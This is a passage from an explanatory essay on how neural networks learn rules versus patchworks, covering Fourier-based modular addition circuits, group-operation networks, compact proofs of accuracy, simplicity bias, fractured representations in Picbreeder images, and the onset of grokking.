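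Researchers tested whether the network depends on these waves by deleting parts of its computation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. The output layer uses the hidden units' activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers erased those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. This is the kind of evidence that Freeborn's derivation condition requires, because it shows that the circles produce the answers.

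The researchers also followed the circles through training, using two measures:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five frequencies in the scores and deletes the rest. It shows how well the circles work on their own.
- **Excluded loss** deletes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training questions. Memorized answers should survive this, since they are spread over all the frequencies.

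During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorizing. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on held-out questions stayed flat. The network was coming to depend on the circles long before its test results improved. (The researchers attribute this shift largely to weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters.)

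Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results with other prime moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm outside transformers, in a recurrent network, which takes in its inputs one after another. The paper's interventions on the weights confirm that accuracy depends on the Fourier frequencies.

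### Freeborn's version of the experiment

Freeborn repeated the experiment with a network of two layers instead of one, and trained it on 60 percent of the questions instead of 30. Freeborn also left out the equals sign that Nanda and colleagues had placed after the two numbers, and read the answer at the second number instead of at the sign.

Freeborn took the Fourier transform of the trained network's scores over the grid of all input pairs and found it concentrated in a small part of the possible frequencies. Freeborn calls this "further, strong evidence" that the network contains a model of modular addition, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a lookup table would produce concentration too. If a complete table gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, its Fourier transform is zero at all but 113 of the 12,769 points, and those 113 lie on one diagonal. Any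 system that is right everywhere, and about equally confident everywhere, will therefore show concentration on that diagonal. Concentration on a few points of the diagonal would be more informative, because the table spreads its strength evenly over all 113.

The scores are also outputs, which alone can't show what happens inside the network. Freeborn doesn't try to reconstruct the network in detail and cites Nanda and colleagues for the mechanism. The conclusion that the network is right "for the right kind of reason" is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from ablations of a similar network, not the one Freeborn trained.

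### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks don't all solve modular addition in the same way. If so, a mechanism found in one network may not apply to another. The identities in step 2 multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. A transformer can do this with attention, which sets how strongly each position in the input draws on the others, because attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. Zhong and colleagues trained some transformers with normal attention on addition modulo 59, and others in which every position always counted equally. The fixed-attention networks could only add the coordinates at that stage, but they also solved the task.

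The researchers call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza method takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$ on the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on $a+b$. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center, and the lines for different sums divide the circle into slices. To find the answer, the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in. It still has to double the angle, and to ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both jobs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

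$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is a flaw because it shrinks to nearly zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 are all at the center, though the sums are different. The network makes up for this by using more circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. It reached 91.4 percent with three circles and 100 percent with six, while a clock network needed only three to reach 100 percent.

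By Votsis's standard of unity, the pizza algorithm is one procedure rather than a patchwork, even though it combines several imperfect circles that compensate for each other's flaws. Every circle applies the same principle to the whole domain, so evidence that one pair's midpoint gives the right sum also supports the method for other pairs.

Another result from the same experiments casts more doubt on the idea that networks learn a single rule. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test of whether a network's embedding was circular. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers passed, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers didn't analyze in detail. Freeborn's network had two layers, and about 10 percent of Zhong's two-layer networks passed.

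Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the division into clocks and pizzas. They studied the hidden units just after the attention stage, taking all the units with the same frequency as a group. Before the ReLU, each of these units computes roughly

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi')$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. They proved that if the two phases always match, the group's values for all possible questions lie on a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the values lie on a torus. The clock's circle can't arise at this stage from such units.

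They then checked trained networks, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The clock network also had the disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99 percent of the variation in a group of units. Across hundreds of networks, those with normal attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Only a design that kept the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ in separate slots produced the torus, and the disc is a flattened projection of the torus.

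The original differences still remain. Zhong and colleagues had also scored networks from 0 to 1 on how independent their confidence in the right answer is of the distance between $a$ and $b$. Their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their example clock network scored 0.85. The two groups disagree partly about how different two networks can be and still count as running the same algorithm.

### How units that only add can multiply

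If the hidden units add waves of $a$ and $b$, something else must supply the products in the trigonometric identities. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced these products in a simpler network, with no attention and one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on addition modulo 23. Each unit's input weights formed a wave with a single frequency, and its output weights formed a wave with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase.

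For their theory, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring, which is easier to analyze. A unit with phase $\phi$ then contributes the following to the score of candidate $c$:

$$\big(\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi)\big)^2\,\cos(wc + 2\phi)$$

Squaring a sum gives a product, since $(u+v)^2$ contains $2uv$. It also gives terms that have nothing to do with the right answer, so a single unit is a poor guide. But within each frequency the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. Averaging the expression over all phases leaves

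$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(w(2b-c))$$

The first term is the score from step 4. The other two wrongly favor the answers $2a$ and $2b$, at half the strength. For 110 + 5 modulo 113, such a network would add some score to 107 (110 doubled) and 10 (5 doubled), but the right answer would still score highest. He and colleagues therefore describe the whole network as approximating a "flawed indicator function", and compare the averaging to a majority vote that cancels the noise of individual units.

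No single unit in this network performs modular addition. The units implement the rule only together, so someone who looked at a few of them separately might well conclude that the network was a patchwork of special cases.

He and colleagues assumed from the start that waves were the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data. If the first number is fixed at $x$, the right answer is the second number shifted by $x$ places. Shifting by $x$ and then by $y$ is the same as shifting by $x+y$. All these shifts share one set of patterns, the Fourier waves, and each shift only multiplies each wave by a constant. Wang and colleagues showed that when the initial weights are small, each frequency therefore grows or fades almost independently of the others early in training. Their result makes it less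 likely that researchers find waves only because they look for them.

### Narrowing down the remainder

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes all these networks as using versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders for small moduli can determine its remainder for a large one. Suppose a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each fact alone allows several remainders modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, but only 10 fits both.

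This doesn't apply directly to 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A unit with frequency 14 responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, rather than picking out an exact remainder. The numbers closest to the answer 2 on that circle are 10 and 107, then 18 and 99, and so on in steps of eight. A unit with another frequency responds to a different neighborhood of 2, and the right answer is the number that all the neighborhoods share.

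This account explains why a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies, chosen at random and equally weighted, for addition modulo $n$. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than 0.4. For a modulus of one million, twelve frequencies give the same odds of a somewhat larger lead, while a lookup table would need a trillion entries. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

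A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency. For example, the network of He and colleagues learned all 11 for modulus 23. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this reduction but say they don't know why it happens.

McCracken and colleagues also found that a single wave described each first-layer unit well, in both transformers and simpler networks, with up to four layers. This makes it more likely that the many networks that failed the circularity test of Zhong and colleagues were doing something related to what the others did. The account unifies these networks by leaving out how each one combines its waves. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

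There is probably one rule-like solution at this level of abstraction, at least for the designs researchers have examined, but there are several at the level of exact formulas. Freeborn's definition doesn't depend on whether there is one solution or several, because it requires only that the internal relations match those of addition and produce the answers.

### Rearranging five objects

Researchers have had a similar dispute about harder tasks of the same family. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another operation in the set and each can be undone. The turns of a clock hand form a simple group. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called $S_5$. In the $S_5$ task, the network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. The order of the two matters, unlike in addition, and there are 14,400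 possible questions.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that networks solve such tasks by representing each operation as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. To score a candidate answer, the network would multiply the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is highest when the candidate is right. When the result is a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the sum is $2\cos\theta$, so the cosine scores of modular addition are a special case.

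Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that individual units respond alike to all the rearrangements in a set called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to third place. In their account, the network finds the answer by ruling out cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had described the units correctly but hadn't explained how they work together. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. In the main example for $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each unit handles one ordered pair of the five. In a complete set of 25 units, everything cancels except the part that depends on how the candidate differs from the right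 answer.

This also explains why networks learn one kind of matrix for $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors has five members for the common kind and ten for the rare one. A complete set of units therefore takes 25 units for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

### Shorter proofs as a test of understanding

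Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and found effects in the same direction. At least in this case, the intervention results were only weak evidence for the account.

They used a stricter test, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced on the task of finding the largest of several numbers. The test uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network has at least a certain accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program can't assume that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but never wrong.

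Two extreme programs can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of how the network works. One always returns zero, which is true of any network but useless. The other tests the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to get close to the exact accuracy with much less work. The record of the program's run can serve as a formal proof, so less work also means a shorter proof.

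For the networks trained on $S_5$, the program worked as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation perfectly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads all others in the idealized network. If the explanation is right, the lead is the same for every question, so checking one question is enough.
3. Calculate the largest possible difference between the scores of the idealized network and those of the real one.
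4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must get all of these right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which answered every question correctly. Checking a network by trying every question took 2.20 seconds on average, while a program based on the researchers' explanation took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. A program based on Stander and colleagues' account gave no guarantee for any of them.

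The researchers could explain many of the failures by inspecting the networks. Some networks lacked units for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for all units varied, and those networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at an inferior solution. These networks answered all 14,400 questions correctly but didn't contain the neat mechanism, so networks with perfect scores haven't necessarily all found the same rule.

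*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade explanations from any source, on both accuracy and simplicity. Because the saving in proof length is a number, the method also partly fills a gap in Freeborn's account, which relies on an "effective" description length without saying how to measure it. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but failure to get one may only mean that nobody has found a clever enough proof. Step 3 has to assume the worst about every deviation from the ideal, and in the original work on compact proofs, the accumulation of small, patternless errors was a key obstacle. This is likely to be a much bigger problem in large networks.

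### What the rule leaves out

A network that uses the rotation method perfectly has still learned only addition modulo 113. The modulus is built into the network rather than given as an input. It determines every angle in the embedding and the size of the output layer, which has one output for each of the 113 answers. For modulus 127, the network would need new angles for all its numbers, 14 more inputs and 14 more outputs, whereas the one-line procedure would need a single edit. Freeborn concedes in a footnote that the fixed modulus, the encoding of the numbers and the decoding rule do "substantial work", and that the experiment doesn't suggest any general grasp of arithmetic.

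The number symbols are just as restricted, because they aren't made of digits. The network can't build 200 from parts it already knows, the way the student who carries digits can.

The mechanism also differs between operations. Furuta and colleagues, in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), compared networks trained on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. A few frequencies usually dominate in addition, while multiplication is distinguished by waves that tend toward pure sines or pure cosines. For some operations, nobody has an exact algorithm to compare the network with, which makes it much harder to establish what rule, if any, the network has found.

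## Why do networks so often settle for a patchwork?

Some of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained to combine rearrangements answered all 14,400 questions correctly without containing the neat mechanism. Freeborn expects most trained networks to be untidy in a similar way, and calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. The explanation has three parts. First, patchwork solutions are available because a large network can devote separate resources to separate parts of its subject. Second, training finds them early because it works by small adjustments, and fitting each part separately is easier than finding a rule that many parts share. Third, they are stable because once the network gets the training answers right, the loss provides little or no signal to reorganize.

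Of these claims, availability has the best support and explains the least.

### Fitting pure noise

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", and the other frog photographs wouldn't help to predict that label. A network can get such labels right only by storing them. For 50,000 images in ten categories, that takes about 166,000 bits, since each label takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. Networks with millions of parameters nevertheless fitted the random labels perfectly. The same kind of network also generalized well when trained on the real labels.

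As Freeborn explains, this upset an older expectation that memorization would take over once a model had enough capacity for it. The experiment shows that memorized solutions are available. But the same design memorized noise and generalized from real labels, so its capacity can't explain which it does. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that the network that generalized best in its experiments had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

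### Flat pieces with shared parts

Freeborn also supports availability with the geometry of ReLU networks, which compute a different linear formula in each region of the input space. Consider a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is on (passing its input along) on one side of a boundary and off on the other. Within a region, the pattern of on and off units stays the same. If $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on in region $k$ and a 0 for each that is off, the slope of the network's formula there is

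$$A_k = W_2 D_k W_1$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same everywhere. Crossing one boundary switches one unit on or off, so the formulas on the two sides differ only by that unit's contribution.

One of Freeborn's networks, which learned the shape of a hilly landscape, shows how much the pieces share. It had three inputs, two hidden layers of 24 units each, and about 700 parameters. The 24 boundaries of its first layer can cut three-dimensional space into as many as 2,325 regions, and the second layer can cut these further. Giving each of those 2,325 regions its own linear formula would take four numbers per region, or 9,300 in all, so the network has too few parameters to treat them as unrelated cases.

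So a single principle can connect the flat pieces. The absolute value, $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, has two flat pieces but follows one rule and has perfect mirror symmetry. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues also used ReLU units, and it added by rotation. Freeborn accepts that local computations can track real structure if they are coherently organized. Shared parameters don't guarantee that organization, though, since a ReLU network that has memorized random labels shares its parameters too. Flat pieces are therefore not evidence for either a rule or a patchwork.

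### An inbuilt Occam's razor

If solutions that fail outside the training data are so abundant, it is puzzling that networks ever avoid them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this on a task small enough to count every possibility. Each input is a string of seven digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 128 inputs, and the output is a single 0 or 1. The network trains on 64 inputs and then predicts the outputs for the other 64.

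About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and only one of them gets the whole test half right. A learner that chose among them at random would get half of the test cases right on average. Networks did far better when the function they had to learn was simple.

To find out why, Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random settings of the parameters, without any training, and recorded which function each setting produced. The probability of a function $f$ fell steeply with its complexity:

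$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $K(f)$ is the estimated compressed size, in bits, of the list of the function's 128 outputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already found the same pattern in ReLU networks.

Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. A function picked uniformly at random has about a one in two million chance of having a complexity exactly 20 bits below the maximum. In the networks, the exponential preference for simple functions roughly cancels this growth, so a random setting of the weights is about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one.

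Earlier studies had found this bias toward simple functions but couldn't change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using networks whose units compute tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and increasing the spread of the initial random weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. The altered networks still fitted all 64 training inputs, but when the target was simple, they made many more mistakes on the other 64 than the original networks did. When the target was very complex, both versions did badly.

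Although training does not set parameters at random, the preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) cites evidence that gradient training finds each function about as often as random sampling restricted to parameters that fit the training data. If so, training doesn't need to search for simple functions, because they take up a disproportionate share of the parameter space.

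This is a serious problem for Freeborn's claim about discoverability as a general claim, though it may still hold for some tasks. In modular addition, networks memorize the training questions first even though the rule fits on one line, so a rule that is short to write down isn't necessarily easy for a network to find.

### When the simplest cue is a shortcut

A preference for simple functions also doesn't guarantee the right function. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, some simple and some complex. They scrambled one set of features at a time to see which ones the trained networks used. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. This held for several architectures, optimizers and methods of regularization, on synthetic data and images.

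In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues proved a version of this result. If a straight boundary can separate the two categories, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that separates them, however many other useful features the data contain. The networks could learn the neglected features, though. When Morwani and colleagues trained further networks on features that earlier ones had not used, the combined system was much more robust to noise.

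These results suggest that Freeborn misclassifies shortcuts. Freeborn describes them as "locally adequate, region-specific" solutions, the kind that small adjustments would reach first. But the position rule for stars and moons covers every training image with one compact principle. A network can therefore miss the genuine rule either by learning too many separate responses or by learning a single response that is too simple. More pressure toward simplicity might fix the first problem but worsen the second.

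Description length helps to explain when a network will move beyond a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right for 90 percent of the training images, while the genuine rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes costs about 0.47 bits per image, so the totals for $n$ images are

$$20 + 0.47n \quad \text{and} \quad 500$$

The shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 1,020 images, after which the genuine rule does. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that networks' choices of features changed as this kind of calculation predicts when the data grew. But if the shortcut is right for every training image, as position was for the stars and moons, more images of the same kind will never make the longer rule worthwhile.

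*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* turns this into practical advice. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so an apparently trivial solution to a visual problem deserves suspicion. The paper therefore uses a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts. If that network can solve a hard task, the dataset probably contains one.

### After the training answers are right

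Freeborn thinks that stability is the most important part of the explanation, and that a network will keep a successful patchwork indefinitely unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, pushes it to change.

This is too strong, partly because right answers don't make the loss zero. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which is about 0.01 at 99 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent. The weights therefore keep changing after the network gets every training example right, although the loss rewards greater confidence and doesn't directly reward finding a common rule.

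The training method can also favor some solutions over others with the same loss. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. According to *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), the finite steps and random batches act like an extra penalty on large gradients. The paper proves that this penalty leads certain linear networks to the same internal representation, apart from rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ and they receive their inputs in different forms. So the full training process may determine a network's internal representation even when the loss alone does not.

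Stochastic gradient descent can consistently lead to solutions that aren't the simplest. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied networks trained only to reproduce their input. The simplest method is for every layer to pass the input along unchanged, but the trained networks tended to transform it in one layer and undo the transformation in the next. They settled on characteristic versions of this method from many different starting points.

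Freeborn's "indefinitely" also conflicts with experiments on grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which networks moved from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay. Freeborn's claim is better supported for shortcuts that fit every training example. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that when simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network can effectively forget the others, including the random features it started with. It then has fewer features from which to build a better solution.

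### Two networks, one skull

So far, the evidence has mostly concerned which function a network learns. Kumar and colleagues address how the network computes that function. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce bad internal structure even when the outputs are perfect.

The comparison of two networks that draw the same skull depends on how pictures developed on Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own small network, and chose the most interesting ones. The program then altered and recombined the chosen networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, so a person could find the skull without looking for one. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled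 a face.

For the comparison, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers and units, starting from random weights, to reproduce the finished picture. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels.

Each hidden unit in such a network also has a value for every pixel, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetrical early and stayed that way, and only 24 of them were distinct. The trained network's units showed irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers.

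Kumar and colleagues describe two separate defects:

- A representation is *fractured* if the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. The network trained to draw a butterfly encoded the left and right wings separately, although one is nearly the mirror image of the other.
- It is *entangled* if things that should vary independently affect each other. In the network trained to draw an apple, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

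In the opposite case, a *unified factored representation*, the network encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

### Turning one weight at a time

The researchers tested these descriptions with *weight sweeps*, in which they varied one weight, held the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull network mostly broke the symmetry and smeared the image.

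Kumar and colleagues published a selection of their sweeps. They say they chose ones that show both kinds of network most favorably while still representing the majority, and they also released the complete set.

A more technical objection is that the trained network may look disorganized only because of how Kumar and colleagues examined it. Braun and colleagues showed that one can mix a linear network's hidden values without changing its outputs, so a tidy representation could look chaotic when viewed one unit at a time. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the hidden activity along its main directions of variation, which made the trained network look slightly more organized but nothing like the evolved one. They also swept random combinations of weights instead of single weights, and the difference between the networks remained. The messy patterns also appeared in standard networks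 made only of ReLU units, so Picbreeder's unusual mixture of units wasn't responsible.

It is harder to say what did cause the difference, because the two networks differ in how they were found, in the order in which they acquired their features, and in whether anyone was aiming at the final picture. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone. They cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got networks much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the search method, which would make Freeborn's emphasis on gradient-based adjustment too narrow.

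Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that wiring also matters. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights from random values, gradient training produced partly organized, often symmetrical features. They also computed a score from weight sweeps, in which they changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a model that interprets images whether the result was still, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes.

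Removing units that duplicated others, and retraining after each round, raised the score above zero. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods all scored zero. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. The score is a rough measure, because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass. The paper's theory of the peak is less convincing than its experiments. Under that theory, nearly all solutions at the ideal size are well organized, but the paper's own calculations put the share below 5 percent for a task with two parts, and much lower for tasks with more.

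### From one picture to a large model

A skull network is much smaller than a language model, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the two are more comparable than they look, because the picture is the network's complete behavior and so corresponds to everything a language model would do on every possible input. An important difference is that the skull network trains on every pixel of a single picture, and its objective doesn't reward anything it would save by using symmetry. A language model encounters the same regularity in countless settings and can't store them all, so it has more to gain from a shared mechanism.

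Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility. They suggest that a network that had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, might at some point begin to represent skulls as symmetrical, but they did not test this. In the closest experiment so far, Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three different pictures, and its organized structure disappeared. That result is discouraging, but the evidence is indirect because the pictures were of different objects and shared far less than a collection of skulls would.

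Most of the evidence from language models is about their behavior. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly counted nine things in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it counted ten every time. They take this as a sign that the model used different mechanisms for the same addition. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have unified the mechanisms, or that its training may have covered more cases with separate ones.

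That concession exposes a weakness in the behavioral argument. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, no set of answers could refute the hypothesis. The failures could also have other causes. For example, a model might have a single counting mechanism but sometimes fail to activate it. Settling the question requires looking inside the models. Researchers have done this for arithmetic and found collections of heuristics.

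The follow-up work from 2026 hasn't closed this gap. Do and colleagues note that the original evidence comes from synthetic pictures selected by people. They found similar structure in networks trained on some other images, but it was weaker for natural scenes with varied backgrounds. They studied only simple layered networks, because nobody knows what a well-organized solution would look like in a transformer. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents instead of human visitors, but aimed to reproduce the conditions of the search, not the quality of the networks' internals. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, got more regular internals from gradient descent by adding a second network that penalizes irregular ones, so gradient training doesn't inevitably cause fracture.

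### Patchwork in behavior and patchwork inside

The skull example also shows why it helps to separate two meanings of "patchwork". A network's behavior is patchy if it succeeds on some parts of its domain and fails on others for no good reason. Its representation is patchy if it uses separate mechanisms for work that one could do. The trained skull network has a patchy representation, but its behavior is not patchy.

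A network that has learned a general rule can also perform unevenly. The fault may lie in how it receives its inputs or reports its answers, rather than in the mechanism in between. For example, a pocket calculator with a broken 7 key has a general procedure for addition but fails on every sum that contains a 7.

The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the simplicity results. Mingard and colleagues measure the complexity of a function from its outputs alone. By that measure the two skull networks are almost equally simple, because they draw almost the same picture. So networks could have a built-in bias toward simple functions and still have fractured internal representations.

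Whether internal fracture matters depends on what happens to the network after training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as equivalent to good ones on observed data but different under intervention. If nobody alters the trained skull network, it will keep drawing the skull as well as the evolved one does. Kumar and colleagues worry mainly about networks that must later learn something new or apply an old principle where examples are scarce.

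Weight sweeps test this only indirectly, because they change weights without regard to the error. Further training makes changes that reduce the error, so it might find a useful combination even in a tangled network. Sheppard and colleagues cite Lehman and Stanley (2026), among others, as evidence that Picbreeder's networks are also well suited to continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks one after another. Comparable tests on large models would be more informative than listing more of their mistakes.

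## What moves training from a memorized solution to a rule?

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to report grokking, in which a network finds the rule long after it has memorized its training questions. They trained small transformers on tables of operations such as modular addition and division. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, it got nearly all of those questions right within 1,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the parameters. It barely generalized before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to answer nearly all of the held-out questions correctly.

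For most of that time, from about step 100 to step 100,000, the network's held-out loss rose, which means that it gave the right answers lower and lower probabilities. Anyone who stopped training when this loss began to rise, as many practitioners do, would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

How long a network takes to learn the rule depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was 25 to 30 percent of the table of all combinations, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened the median time by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five percentage points would make learning the rule take five to eight times as long.

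Of the training methods compared on this task, weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters, helped most. With it, networks needed less than half as many examples as with most of the alternatives. Pulling the parameters back toward their starting values instead of toward zero worked nearly as well, so a preference for small weights probably explains only part of the benefit.

### Why a rule can cost less than a memory

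Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why weight decay favors the rule. With weight decay, training lowers the sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training questions. In the second term, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, multiplying all the network's scores by the same number above 1 raises the probability it gives to the right answers, which lowers the first term. But larger scores usually require larger parameters, which raise the second term, so training settles where the two effects balance.

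Suppose a network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms that lead from a question to scores. One has memorized the training questions and the other follows the rule. Weight decay favors the more efficient circuit, which is the one that gives the same scores with smaller parameters. If the rule-following circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first and generalize later. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues found that this delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and that the network never generalized when the rule-following circuit was less efficient.

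The formal argument gives each circuit a strength $w_i$ and a cost $P_i$, which is its parameter norm at strength 1. In a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^\kappa$. A circuit therefore needs a norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$ to reach strength $w_i$, and the total penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\right)^2$$

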